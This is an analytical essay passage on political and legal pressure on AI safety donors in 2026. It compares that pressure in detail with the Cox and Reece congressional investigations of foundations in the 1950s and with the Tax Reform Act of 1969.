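After the Justice Department indicted the Southern Poverty Law Center in April 2026, several sponsors of donor-advised funds, including those linked to Fidelity and Vanguard, restricted or halted payments to it before any verdict. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Raises Concerns Over Donor-Advised Fund Restrictions* describes a letter in which 16 state attorneys general, all opposed to the prosecution, asked the sponsors to reconsider. About a quarter of individual giving in the United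 States passes through such funds, according to Simani, so a freeze can do serious damage. It would hurt AI safety groups with many individual donors more than those with a direct grant from the Good Ventures Foundation.

#### A tax on large foundations

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have raised the excise tax on private foundations' net investment income from a flat 1.39 per cent to rates that increased with a foundation's assets, up to 10 per cent for those with $5 billion or more. The Senate removed the increase, and the law Trump signed in July 2025 left the rate unchanged.

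The Good Ventures Foundation would have been in the top band. Forbes India's *Change agents* put its assets at about $10 billion, which agrees with the tax filing that Protos cited. The tax applies to dividends, interest and realised gains, after expenses, and not to the assets themselves. If $10 billion earned 5 per cent in a year, the taxable income would be $500 million:

- at 1.39 per cent, 0.0139 × $500 million = $6.95 million
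- at 10 per cent, 0.10 × $500 million = $50 million

Moskovitz and Tuna could afford the difference of about $43 million, which is 7 per cent of the $600 million or more they gave away in the 2025 fiscal year. But if the foundation sold its Anthropic shares at a gain of $7 billion, near the upper limit of what the stake was worth in May 2026, the tax on the gain alone would rise from $97 million to $700 million. A higher rate would therefore give Good Ventures a reason to keep the shares that cause its conflict of interest, although it could avoid much of the tax by giving shares directly to charities, which could then sell them.

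The bill would have taxed the Gates Foundation and other very large foundations at the same rate, whatever causes they funded. It would not have taxed donors' personal wealth, so Moskovitz could have kept giving to public charities from the roughly $11 billion he holds outside the foundation.

### After the November elections

The House majority controls the chamber's share of these powers because it chooses the committee chairs, who issue most subpoenas. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so the demands to the Singham groups and the Sixteen Thirty Fund will expire in January 2027 unless the new House renews them.

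In a letter to Donald Trump Jr. on 18 November, soon after the vote, Oversight Democrats (2026) claimed "a sweeping mandate" from voters and said they would act on it in the 120th Congress, which convenes in January. Under a Democratic majority, Smith, Comer and Moolenaar would lose their committee chairs. Their Democratic successors would have little reason to pursue Moskovitz, a large donor to the party, although Democrats who distrust billionaires might still ask who pays for AI policy staff.

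Scrutiny could also shift to different financial interests. The letter's sources include a *Washington Post* report that Trump and his sons had invested heavily in AI while he resisted calls for a slowdown. IBTimes UK's *Trump Jr.'s Investment Firm Faces Expanded Probe* reports that Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, has asked four companies for two years of communications with Trump Jr.'s firm. Trump has already made such inquiries harder through an executive order of 20 November. It requires federal contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their government work, and to follow instructions on what to withhold.

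The administration will control the IRS, the Justice Department and the terrorism task forces until January 2029, whichever party wins the House. These bodies hold the powers that can harm a donor most, of those described here.

### Effects on AI safety groups so far

By late September, the administration's campaign had not made Americans less worried about AI. Forlini reported that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, and cited a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

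The campaign may have had nothing to do with this rise in concern. Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Trump's reply all happened within about a week, so the polls cannot separate their effects. Concern might have risen further if the administration had kept quiet.

Access to politicians seems to have improved, at least among Democrats. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute arranged to meet one representative in September and ended up answering questions from about six as others dropped in. This is Soares's own account, relayed by thezvi, who shares his views. The White House has been less welcoming, but that began before the memo. Months earlier, officials advised Anthropic's staff against a meeting with Trump because, one of them told Axios, "Dario's a little too weird" for him.

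Grants have not visibly fallen. The Tarbell Center announced its $10 million programme in October, after the attacks on its donors, and METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices that month. But Coefficient Giving planned its 2026 commitments before September, so any effect on its decisions would take longer to show. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the only funder known to have withdrawn a grant that autumn, and it withdrew that one grant in response to the researcher's own public statements.

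There is less evidence about donations and recruitment. Robinson told AFP that the movement was "on an up right now" after several difficult years, and pointed to attendance at its conference in New York in mid-October. AFP's report gives no attendance figure, and many attendees had probably bought their tickets before the campaign started. Figures for new pledges and job applications before and after September would be more informative.

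Even an inquiry that leads to no further action can be expensive. The Treasury sent the anti-war group CodePink about a dozen detailed questions about a trip to Cuba. Medea Benjamin, a co-founder of the group, said in a video that answering them meant hiring a lawyer and using "a lot of staff time". Coefficient Giving could easily handle such an inquiry, but a grantee with five employees might have to stop its other work for weeks. This gives small groups a reason to avoid attention even before they are questioned.

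Some people were already distancing themselves from the movement's name. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not "identify with that terminology", and by the end of that year Tuna preferred to "emphasise the ideas over the label". When Humans First became a conservative organisation in April 2026, its progressive staff left to start their own group, according to The Dossier. All of this happened before the Pentagon's first post, so the campaign can at most have accelerated it.

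## Congress against the foundations, 1952 to 1969

Between 1952 and 1954, two House committees investigated whether America's largest foundations were funding subversion. Neither inquiry led to a law. Congress did pass a law regulating foundations in 1969, but by then its main complaints were tax avoidance and foundation money in elections.

### The Cox Committee

Eugene Cox, a conservative Democrat from Georgia, first asked the House to investigate foundations in August 1951. One of his examples was a Cornell University series of studies on civil liberties, funded by the Rockefeller Foundation. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation and Civil Liberties During the Early Cold War*, the series covered loyalty checks on government employees and the House Un-American Activities Committee, which looked for communists in public life. Cox objected to Walter Gellhorn,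 a Columbia law professor who was one of the series' authors and whom the committee had investigated. Cox wrongly believed that Gellhorn administered the grant.

The full House never considered that resolution. Cox brought it back in 1952, and on 4 April the House adopted it as House Resolution 561 by 194 votes to 158. *Leaders of Aggressive Congressional Investigations of Philanthropy*, a history from the conservative Capital Research Center, reports that 100 Democrats and 94 Republicans voted in favour, so the inquiry began with support from both parties.

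Under the resolution, the new committee had to find out which foundations were spending money on anything other than their founding purposes. It had to look especially for spending on "un-American and subversive activities" and on purposes "not in the interest or tradition of the United States". A foundation's spending could fit the last description without breaking any law. Speaker Sam Rayburn appointed the seven members in May, with Cox as chairman. JTA's *Congressional Body Set-up to Investigate Tax-exempt Groups* (1952) reported at the time that members of Congress had warned that Jewish organisations might also come under investigation.

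The House Select Committee to Investigate Foundations received its $75,000 only in July and had to report by 1 January. Its *Final Report of the Select Committee to Investigate Foundations and Other Organizations* (1953) pointed out that English royal commissions had once spent 18 years on a similar task. The committee's staff sent questionnaires to more than 1,500 organisations and interviewed over 200 people, and the committee heard about 40 witnesses. It could not obtain the presidential order it needed to read foundations' tax returns.

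On 22 December 1952, the committee's lawyer read Cox a draft of the first half of the report, and Cox approved it. Cox died two days later. Brooks Hays, a Democrat from Arkansas, took over as acting chairman and submitted the report on 1 January 1953.

### Few communists and a draft disclosure law

The committee estimated that slightly more than 1,000 foundations had an endowment of at least $50,000 and a programme of giving. They held about $2.6 billion and spent $133 million in 1950. Ford had about $500 million and Rockefeller $300 million, together nearly a third of the total. Even so, foundations supplied only about 3 cents of each dollar of American philanthropy.

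The committee members believed that the Communist Party had set out some 20 years earlier to infiltrate foundations and had captured a few small ones. The most embarrassing example was Alger Hiss, a former State Department official and former president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom a jury had convicted of perjury in a case about Soviet spying. As far as the committee could learn, Hiss had taken no official action at the Endowment to help communism.

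The nearest thing to a statistic on communists among grantees came from the Guggenheim Foundation, which gave fellowships to scholars and artists. Government agencies had mentioned 40 of its more than 2,000 fellows unfavourably, and another 41 had ten or more "citations", which in the committee's view made them extremely bad risks. Together they were at most about 4 per cent of the fellows, and the share who were actually communists was presumably lower, because a citation was an accusation.

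The committee called the number of grants to communists and sympathisers alarming in total but "surprisingly small" as a proportion. It attributed most of them to a gullibility that many loyal citizens had shared, and concluded that "on balance the record of the foundations is good".

Many critics made the looser charge that foundations had promoted socialism without being communist. In response, the committee distinguished communism from lawful criticism of the existing order, and studying a subject from teaching people to believe in it. It also recalled the opposite fear, raised during a congressional investigation in 1915, that foundations would serve "vested wealth, privilege and reaction", and thought neither fear justified.

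The members were less comfortable about who ran the foundations. Several people sat on more than one board, and most trustees came from New York or nearby. The committee thought this understandable, since the large foundations had their offices there, but it wanted more trustees from west of the Hudson River to reduce public distrust. It said it did not know enough to answer whether foundations' power over grants had moved the "center of gravity" of universities outside the universities.

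The committee's main recommendation was that foundations account to the public. The largest foundations already published detailed annual reports, and one trustee told the committee that foundations should operate "with glass pockets". Many small family foundations objected because their donors did not want anyone to know how much they gave. The committee's draft bill tried to satisfy both sides. Foundations would have to publicly disclose the recipient, amount and purpose of every grant, but they would report every donor of more than $200 only to the tax authority. A foundation that wilfully failed to report would lose its tax exemption for the year.

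The committee left two other questions to the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee: whether rich families used foundations to keep control of their companies, and whether they used them to avoid tax. Both mattered much more in 1969 than anything the investigating committee had found about communists.

### Why Reece reopened the matter

B. Carroll Reece, a Tennessee Republican and former chairman of his party's national committee, had sat on the Cox Committee and signed its report. In a note under his signature, he acknowledged that he had missed part of the hearings, but wrote that the committee had had too little time, that large sums of tax-exempt money were being spent "without public accountability", and that the next Congress might usefully continue the work.

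The November elections had given Republicans control of that Congress. In July 1953 the House approved Reece's new inquiry by 209 votes to 163. By the Capital Research Center's count, Democratic votes in favour had fallen from 100 to 69, while Republican votes had risen from 94 to 140. Time quoted Reece as saying there was evidence of a "diabolical conspiracy" behind the financing of communism and socialism in the United States. *Solid Foundations*, a critical student editorial in The Harvard Crimson, pointed out that he had won his first appropriation with this claim.

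Reece later gave a milder explanation. In his preface to *Foundations*, a book by his committee's lawyer (Wormser, 1958), he wrote that the Cox Committee had "virtually abandoned" its project. He still wanted to know how far the large foundations were encouraging "Marxist tendencies".

### Norman Dodd's report

Norman Dodd, Reece's director of research, submitted his report on 10 May 1954, the day the hearings began. *The Dodd Report to the Reece Committee on Foundations* (Dodd, 1954) lists eight criticisms of the Cox inquiry. Some are reasonable, such as that the inquiry had too little time and did not put trustees under oath. Another is that nobody asked foundations why they did not support "projects of a pro-American type".

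Dodd decided that foundations' own records could not show what their grants had achieved, so he started with the growth of the federal government between 1933 and 1936 and worked back to its causes. In those years, President Roosevelt's administration took on much of the responsibility for Americans' economic welfare. Dodd called this a "revolution", though a peaceful one that an overwhelming majority had consented to. He thought the majority could not have consented unless schools and universities had prepared it to.

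Dodd's staff then looked at the organisations that connected foundations with education, including the Social Science Research Council and the American Council of Learned Societies, through which foundations supported academic research, and the National Education Association, which represented teachers. Dodd said that these organisations had described their cooperation as "an interlock". He wrote that together the groups produced a curriculum "designed to indoctrinate the American student". In his account, the research councils developed the curriculum, the teachers' and universities' associations supplied the demand for it, and groups such as the Progressive Education Association and the Anti-Defamation League promoted it.

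Dodd also raised foreign policy. He thought grants, chiefly from the Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations, had turned American education towards an "international view-point" and trained people to advise the executive branch.

He also hedged. His foreword praised foundations for unparalleled public benefits and thanked them for cooperating. He called his conclusions exploratory and wrote that "in no sense should they be considered proved". Readers could easily miss this caveat, since he said he was stating it only once to avoid qualifying each statement. The Harvard Crimson's *Private Foundations Charged With Subversion of Morals* later quoted him as attacking the Ford Foundation for "its support of Communism and socialist propaganda". He was much more careful about Ford in the printed report, where he asked the trustees to make sure that their work was in the public interest and complained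 about a pamphlet that left the list of grievances out of the Declaration of Independence.

### The network argument

Dodd's case has five premises:

1. Between 1933 and 1936 the federal government changed so much that the change amounted to a revolution.
2. Voters would not have accepted it unless education had prepared them.
3. Foundation grants had produced the change in education.
4. The organisations that distributed the grants acted together.
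5. The result was against the public interest, or subversive.

The weakest step in Dodd's argument is his claim about voters, since few people would dispute that government grew in the 1930s. Dean Rusk, president of the Rockefeller Foundation and later secretary of state, replied to the claim in a sworn statement reported in Time's *We Pay Our Way*. He said Dodd had ignored the Great Depression and two world wars, any of which might persuade people to want a more active government. He added that some of the new measures had survived changes of party control. In his view, many of the committee's complaints were really about the government and the electorate.

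Dodd had evidence for the grants in the third premise but not for their effects, and he admitted that the effects could not be measured from foundations' records "with any degree of accuracy". His method also made a foundation connection easy to find. If foundations pay for much of a country's social science, anyone who traces the funding behind social scientists' ideas will usually find a foundation, even behind ideas that Dodd liked.

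The groups did cooperate, but Dodd wrote that they were "bound by a common interest" rather than by dependence on a single source of money. Robert Hutchins, who ran the Fund for the Republic, a civil liberties organisation created by the Ford Foundation, thought it absurd to call this an intellectual cartel. He joked that the investigation had made the foundations "huddle together in self-defense", and that another one might turn them into a cartel. He did not address a better objection, which was that large foundations let the same few councils choose who received their money, so a scholar whom one council rejected might have had few other places to apply.

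Dodd also noticed that foundations could use these arrangements to avoid responsibility. The Carnegie Corporation had put about $250,000 into the project behind *An American Dilemma*, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal's study of race in the United States. A notice in the book said that the grant did not imply approval of its contents, which Dodd found evasive. To Myrdal, the notice was a guarantee of independence, and Dodd would have had a stronger complaint against a foundation that approved every sentence.

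The last premise conflicts with Dodd's own definition of subversive action as an attempt to alter the principle or form of American government "by other than constitutional means". A change that most voters had supported does not fit that definition.

### Wayne Hays and the committee's money

Wormser's appendix gives the fullest account of what went wrong inside the committee. It is one side's story, and its villain is Wayne Hays, an Ohio Democrat who had consistently voted against investigating foundations. (He was not the Brooks Hays who finished the Cox report.)

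Reece had asked for $125,000 in 1953 and received $50,000. In February 1954 he introduced *H. Res. 433*, which asked for up to $120,000 more. According to Wormser, Hays then offered to vote for the money if Reece dismissed two of his researchers and let Hays keep an assistant on the staff to help with a minority report. Reece agreed, but the House Administration Committee still gave him only $65,000.

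Wormser thought one of the two dismissals "tragic", because the researcher, a Dr Ettinger, had started surveys of foundation grants to colleges and of the links between foundations and academic journals. Nobody finished these surveys, which might have tested the network argument better than Dodd's approach did. Hays also objected angrily to a file on Alfred Kinsey, the sex researcher, and threatened to oppose any further funding unless the staff dropped the subject.

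Reece's funding was less meagre than Wormser implies. Reece received $115,000 in all, more than twice the roughly $50,000 the Cox Committee had spent. But his inquiry lasted about 17 months, while Cox's money had covered six, so Reece's monthly budget was about a fifth smaller than Cox's.

Some of the obstruction came from Reece's own party. In February 1954 Karl Le Compte, the Republican chairman of the Administration Committee, took both of the inquiry's lawyers off the payroll over a supposed conflict of interest, and they returned to it only after Wormser appealed to the Speaker. The staff had asked in November 1953 to see the confidential part of foundations' tax filings, but they didn't get access until April 1954, a month before the hearings. Wormser suspected that foundations had powerful friends. Hays had told him that someone at "the White House" had asked for help to shut down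 the committee, but the only evidence for this is Wormser's memory of what Hays said. The Republican leadership may instead have thought that the inquiry would embarrass the party.

#### The hearings stop

The House Special Committee to Investigate Tax-Exempt Foundations held hearings on 19 days between 10 May and 9 July 1954. According to The Harvard Crimson, one witness said that Kinsey's foundation-funded work had weakened American morals, and another complained that Myrdal, in his book, saw too much that was shoddy in American society. Others attacked the educational ideas of Hutchins and the philosopher John Dewey.

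The three Republicans then outvoted the two Democrats to end the public hearings, just as witnesses for the foundations had begun to appear. Foundations could send sworn written statements instead. The official reason, according to Time's *Report Card*, was to speed up the investigation and develop the facts "in an orderly and impartial manner", but Hays gave a different explanation.

The majority's decision to take the foundations' answers in writing damaged the inquiry's credibility more than Hays's bargaining over staff had. The public had heard witnesses make the accusations in a hearing room but would have to read the answers. The decision also hurt the accusers. One complaint about the Cox inquiry had been that nobody put the trustees under oath. The foundations now answered under oath, but because their answers were written, no member could ask a follow-up question.

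Rusk responded to the charges one at a time in his statement. He answered the complaint that the Rockefeller Foundation neglected pro-American work by citing its 35-year campaign against yellow fever, in which some of its people had died. He argued that educated Americans should know something about other countries, and that it was not Congress's place to settle whether scholars should rely on observation or on general principles. H. Rowan Gaither, Ford's president, denied that his foundation had spent any money on subversion, politics or propaganda.

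### Two reports and a speech

The majority report of December 1954 found that, with some exceptions, foundations had not directly supported organisations that worked for communism. But it also found, as quoted in Philanthropy Daily, that some large foundations had "directly supported 'subversion' in the true meaning of that term", which the report explained as undermining the country's protective concepts and principles. Under that meaning, a foundation could be subversive without helping communists or breaking the law.

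All three Republicans signed the report, but Angier Goodwin of Massachusetts, who had also served on the Cox Committee, attached a statement that rejected its main points and stood by the Cox findings. Only two of the five members, Reece and Jesse Wolcott of Michigan, fully supported the conclusions. Hays and the other Democrat, Gracie Pfost of Idaho, refused to sign. In their minority report, they wrote that the majority had convicted the foundations by "barbaric" procedures, and they called the hostility of Reece and his staff "pathological".

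Hutchins replied at the National Press Club in Washington on 26 January 1955, with Reece in the audience. He called the investigation "a fraud" and accused the committee of "giving old words new definitions". The majority had criticised empiricism, a reliance on observation. Hutchins asked why, if Congress could condemn a foundation for that, it could not condemn a college for Presbyterianism. He argued that a tax exemption might oblige an organisation to perform certain services but had never made it answerable for its philosophy.

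Hutchins conceded that Congress could investigate foundations for other reasons. He said some were really tax dodges, public relations devices or schemes to promote the donor's interests, and the government was entitled to find out which. He thought a court should decide such cases by asking whether the money served public or private purposes. Hutchins had an obvious interest in the outcome, since the Ford Foundation supported his organisation, but his test was close to the one Congress eventually used.

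### The case for the inquiry

Wormser's best argument does not depend on his claims about communism. Company managers answer to shareholders, governments to voters and churches to an established set of beliefs. He wrote that the people who run a large foundation answer to none of these, although they control great wealth and can choose their own successors. Because foundations and their donors pay less tax, everyone else pays more, so the public has a right to expect high standards of the trustees.

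That argument has lasted because it holds whether a foundation's politics are left or right. Rusk replied that research and disease control added more to the nation's wealth than the exemption cost. His reply is convincing for yellow fever but harder to apply to a study of curricula or foreign policy, where people disagree about whether the result was a benefit.

Wormser also understood the tax incentives better than most of the inquiry's critics. The Ford family had given its foundation non-voting shares amounting to about 90 per cent of the Ford Motor Company's stock. The gift spared the family the estate tax on those shares, and the family still controlled the company through the voting shares it kept. Wormser thought the Reid Foundation was worse. It held millions of dollars in notes from the publisher of the *New York Herald Tribune*, and the Reece Committee concluded that the foundation's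 real purpose was to help the newspaper and the family that owned it.

He was fairer to foundations in general than the committee's reputation suggests. He said the overwhelming majority had careers "quite beyond any criticism", but credited the inquiry with exposing cases where foundation managers had disguised political aims as charity or education.

Later conservative writers have mostly taken up this part of the case and dropped the claim of conspiracy. John Fonte of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, wrote in 2004 that the Reece report had raised many issues that "prefigured the culture wars". He read it as an intellectual critique of institutions that had betrayed the public trust. Philanthropy Daily has republished part of Wormser's introduction. In its account of Hutchins's speech, it proposes that a new Reece ask today's foundations Hutchins's own question, whether they are using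 the money for charitable, religious, educational or scientific purposes.

As these writers point out and critics of the inquiry often miss, Reece asked about the accountability of tax-exempt wealth well before it became a common subject on the left. But his committee answered by judging the ideas that foundations had funded. Its report also claimed more than the evidence supported, and much of that evidence was testimony from witnesses who disliked particular books.

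### Effects on grantmaking

Kinsey's sex research is the clearest example of work that may have lost foundation funding because of the congressional investigations. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for it through a committee of the National Research Council, starting with $1,600 in 1941 and reaching $40,000 a year by 1947, half of what the foundation gave the committee. Kinsey's *Sexual Behavior in the Human Male* became a bestseller in 1948, and his volume on women followed in 1953. The foundation stopped funding sex research in 1954, the year of the Reece hearings.

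The Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the foundation's papers, gives several causes for the decision, although the date suggests that Congress forced it. Kinsey's royalties were far larger than his grants, and Alan Gregg, the officer who had championed him, had suggested gradually reducing the funding as early as 1948. Statisticians had criticised Kinsey's sampling, and he had refused their advice to use smaller, more representative groups. By 1954 Gregg had become a vice president, and Warren Weaver, who now oversaw the grant in his place, strongly opposed it. The foundation had also grown tired of the controversy, which the congressional attacks had added to.

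The hearings probably influenced when the foundation ended the grants, but it had its own reasons for ending them. Kinsey had warned Gregg in 1949 that the public would take an end to the grants as "a vote of no confidence in the research". He struggled to find other money and died in 1956 with much of his work unpublished.

By contrast, the Rockefeller Foundation stood by the Cornell civil liberties studies, which Cox had attacked by name. Gellhorn visited Joseph Willits, the Rockefeller officer responsible, and asked whether Gellhorn's involvement embarrassed the foundation. Willits told him that only poor or dishonest work could do that. The second series produced nine books, including critical studies of loyalty programmes. This is good evidence that the foundation did not abandon people under attack. But it had approved the main grant of $110,000 in 1948, and its funding of the studies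 ended in 1952, so the case shows that it honoured an existing commitment and is weaker evidence that it would have made a new one.

Rockefeller's leaders conceded little in public. Chester Barnard, Dean Rusk's predecessor, restated the foundation's commitment to academic freedom in September 1952, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Rockefeller Foundation Sets Academic Freedom Position*. In *Oral history interview with Dean Rusk* (1985), Rusk recalled that various people had urged him to start a public relations effort after the investigations. He refused because he did not think charitable money should buy appreciation for charity.

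People at the time disagreed about the hearings' wider effect, partly because they wanted different things to be true. Wormser claimed that "major changes in personnel and in operating principles" had followed, which would vindicate the committee. Hutchins feared that foundations would stop taking risks on controversial subjects. "Who will venture now?" he asked. If both were right, they were describing the same retreat, which Wormser welcomed and Hutchins regretted. Ford's grants for the behavioural sciences and the Fund for the Republic's work on civil liberties were the most exposed programmes, since Dodd had singled out Ford and Hutchins had picked a fight with Reece. To show that Congress frightened foundations away from such work, a historian would have to compare grants and rejected proposals from before and after 1954, and allow for changes of staff like those in the Kinsey case.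 Even then, the evidence would be incomplete, because applications that a cautious foundation discouraged would have left few traces.

### Patman and the tax returns

Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat, began his own campaign in 1961 through his one-member subcommittee of the House Committee on Small Business. He was a populist who distrusted concentrated wealth, and he cared little whether foundations were liberal or conservative. He wanted their tax returns and financial statements.

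Over eight years he produced more than 5,000 pages of reports. The Rockefeller Archive Center credits him with exposing families who had set up foundations with no charitable intent. He calculated that foundations held about $10 billion in 1960, and argued that the "cream" was slipping out of the tax system while ordinary families paid more on their "skim milk incomes". He complained that businesses with charitable status competed unfairly with small firms. In 1962 and 1963 he recommended a moratorium on new tax exemptions for foundations.

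Patman overreached too, even blaming foundations for the stock market's fall in 1962. A contemporary legal assessment, *Foundations and the Patman Committee Report*, found it hard to avoid "the political gloss in which the Report is cast". But his pressure led the Treasury Department to investigate. In 1965 the Treasury cleared most foundations of wrongdoing and rejected his claim that they had excessive influence over the economy. It did confirm some of the abuses, finding that donors and their relatives had done business with their own foundations and that some foundations had accumulated wealth while giving away little or nothing.

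The Treasury therefore proposed to ban transactions that benefited donors and to make foundations spend all their income within a year. It also wanted to limit foundations to 20 per cent of any company whose business was unrelated to their charitable purpose. After 25 years, the donor and people connected to the donor could hold no more than a quarter of the board seats. Unlike Reece, Patman had given Congress a list of practices that it could prohibit without deciding which ideas were American.

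### The Ford grants and the law of 1969

By the late 1960s the government was short of money for the war in Vietnam and President Johnson's social programmes. Then the Treasury disclosed that 21 people with incomes above $1 million had paid no tax in 1967. The Ways and Means Committee opened hearings on general tax reform in 1969 and gave the whole first week to foundations, with Patman as the first witness.

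The Ford Foundation's grants caused the political scandal. After Senator Robert Kennedy's assassination in 1968, Ford awarded more than $130,000 in travel and study grants to eight of his former aides. Such fellowships were common, but these looked like a favour to one politician's staff. In 1967 Ford had also given money to the Cleveland chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality for a voter registration drive, and many people believed the drive had won Carl Stokes the mayor's office. Southern politicians resented similar drives that Ford supported in their region. A donor who chooses where to register voters can have a good idea of who will benefit, even without telling anyone how to vote.

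McGeorge Bundy, the Ford Foundation's president, defended the grants badly. He later admitted that he had arrived tired, and concluded that "the most important single thing to be with congressmen is good humored". John D. Rockefeller 3rd did not help either. He told the committee that his charitable gifts had eliminated his tax liability, but that he had voluntarily paid the government between 5 and 10 per cent anyway. He meant this as evidence of good citizenship, but some members took it to mean that a rich man could decide for himself how much tax to pay. News that two foundations had made payments to the Supreme Court justices Abe Fortas and William O. Douglas added to the damage.

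The House passed its bill in August by 395 votes to 30. The Senate Finance Committee discussed ending every foundation's tax exemption after 40 years. By then foundations had started to coordinate their lobbying, and the 40-year limit did not become law. The Senate passed its version by 69 votes to 22, and President Nixon signed the Tax Reform Act on 30 December 1969. It was the first law to separate private foundations from public charities.

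| Rule for private foundations in 1969 | Position today |
|---|---|
| Excise tax on investment income | In force at a revised rate, 1.39 per cent |
| Minimum amount to pay out each year | In force, revised to 5 per cent of assets |
| Ban on self-dealing between a foundation and its insiders | In force |
| Limits on shareholdings, to prevent control of businesses | In force |
| Tax on lobbying, and restrictions on election activity | In force |
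| Advance approval by the IRS of procedures for grants to individuals | In force |
| Smaller tax advantages for donors than gifts to public charities bring | In force |

Most of these rules go back to Patman and the Treasury. The rule on grants to individuals addressed the kind of suspicion that the Kennedy fellowships had raised, and the restrictions on elections addressed the suspicion about Cleveland. Congressional tax staff wrote in the official explanation of the Act that foundations had become "increasingly active in political and legislative activities" and that some had financed voter registration in certain areas.

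Reece's defenders can fairly say that he warned about political spending 15 years before Congress acted, but Congress defined the problem much more narrowly than he had. It restricted foundations' lobbying and electioneering, and left them free to fund the social science, the international studies and most of the educational experiments that Dodd had objected to.

Foundation leaders took the law as an insult. F. Emerson Andrews, a leading authority on foundations, called it "severely punitive". Alan Pifer, who led the Carnegie Corporation at the time, recalled it as "a black mark" that he thought most foundations had done nothing to deserve, according to a Capital Research Center article. Bundy, whose grants had provoked much of the anger, urged his colleagues to make the new rules work so they would become "permanent safeguards against abuse".

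## How far the comparison with the 1950s holds

Congress has gone after rich donors over the research they paid for before, and it is tempting to use that history as a forecast. The argument goes like this:

1. The attacks on AI safety's donors share important features with the attacks on foundations in the 1950s.
2. Those features produced the outcome in the 1950s.
3. A similar outcome is therefore likely now.

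Some of the shared features are striking, but the claim about causes is weaker, because the large foundations avoided legislation in 1954 and then, in 1969, Congress took them up again and passed a strict law. Anyone who forecasts from this history needs to specify which part they expect to repeat.

### Who has drawn the parallel

Robert Wright's *AI and the New McCarthyism*, published in NonZero, comes closest to making the comparison with the 1950s. Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted an online discussion of AI risk with two American safety advocates and two Chinese experts. Nathan Leamer, who runs the group Build American AI, posted that the Chinese guests belonged to "CCP-controlled organizations", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. Wright thinks such insinuations help the AI industry by discouraging both international agreements and American regulation.

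Wright says the comparison fails in part because Leamer has not tried to get anyone fired for their beliefs. He also thinks Americans fear China less than they feared Soviet communism after the Second World War, and he does not expect anything like the Hollywood blacklists.

Wright writes about people who warn of AI's dangers, not about their funders. Capital Research Center's *A Defensive, Disdainful Response to Congressional Scrutiny of Big Philanthropy* (2020) covers funders but not AI. It asked who might become a new Carroll Reece and found few candidates in Congress. *Are US EAs prepared for democratic backsliding*, a post on an effective altruist forum, warned that "AI oligarchs" might get the state to weaken AI safety advocacy, and that effective altruists might drop global health work to keep their influence over AI. Nobody seems to have published a point-by-point comparison between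 AI safety's donors and the foundations that Cox and Reece investigated, so the one below is new and has not been tested by critics.

### The features compared

| Feature | 1952–54 | 2023–26 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of donors | Over 1,000 foundations, the top two with 31% of assets | One couple behind about half the philanthropic money | Poor |
| Assets against the field | Ford: 19% of all foundation assets | Good Ventures: over five times the field's philanthropic funding for 2026 | Poor |
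| Disloyalty | Socialism and an "international view-point" | "Globalist" ideas and help for China | Fair |
| Network or cartel | "An interlock" of foundations and councils | "Doomer Industrial Complex" | Close |
| People in government | Grants that trained advisers to the executive branch | Fellows in congressional offices and agencies | Fair |
| Private gain | Family control of companies, a side issue | Anthropic shares, a central issue | Partial |
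| Allies | Most Democrats by 1953, and one Republican on Reece's committee | Supporters of AI rules in both parties | Partial |
| Leaders of the attack | Members of Congress and their staff | Officials, investors, industry groups and the press | Poor |
| Legal protection | Few limits on committees | Court rulings and a ban on political requests for audits | Stronger now |

Based on the Cox Committee's figures, the Herfindahl index of concentration among foundations was between 0.05 and 0.13, compared with 0.33 for AI safety philanthropy in 2026. Ford's 19 per cent and Rockefeller's 12 per cent together contribute 0.05. The remaining $1.8 billion adds almost nothing if about a thousand foundations held equal amounts, and at most 0.08, if six foundations the size of Rockefeller held all of it.

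That compares the assets of a whole sector with grants in one field, so it exaggerates the contrast. A single field in the 1950s could depend just as heavily on one donor, as Alfred Kinsey's sex research did on the Rockefeller Foundation. After the foundation withdrew, Kinsey struggled to find other money. AI safety today is in some ways more like Kinsey's institute than like the foundations Reece investigated.

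#### Loyalty and the comparison with Lenin

Dodd had complained that grants gave American education an "international view-point". The memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 made much the same complaint by calling effective altruism "globalist", according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). The Pentagon pledged that the United States "will NEVER be an effective-altruist country", as The Economist noted in a leader reprinted by Hindustan Times.

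Communism also comes up in current criticism of AI safety, but as an analogy. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the American military, wrote that AI safety increasingly resembles Marxism-Leninism. In both, he said, a small group claims special knowledge of the future and concludes that it must restrain everyone else. The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* describes an essay in which he argued that effective altruists were trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. The Economist also brought up Lenin. Both Sankar and The Economist are complaining about a self-appointed elite. Neither alleges that anyone is a communist, and people can share their complaint without suspecting anyone of treason.

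In a recent post, *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican extends the charge of disloyalty from the nation to humanity. The post cites research by the think tank Rethink Priorities in which 32 shrimps have the same "moral weight" as one human. DataRepublican acknowledges that the researchers say they are not setting absolute ratios, but still concludes that effective altruists "do not necessarily consider themselves to be humanity's advocates". The Cox Committee could look for Communist Party members on a list of grants, but it is hard to think what evidence would settle whether someone is loyal to humanity.

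A more moderate version of this complaint is that donors who made their fortunes under American institutions neglect America. The Next Web reported that Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, when asked about it, said that the United States matters and that his organisation funds domestic work, but that other donors already serve that area comparatively well.

The charge of helping China may also persuade fewer people than anti-communism did. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk, told Wright that companies escape regulation simply by saying "But China!", but voters seem harder to persuade. The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes, found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI even after his questions had mentioned the risk from China.

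#### Friends of the cause and friends of the donors

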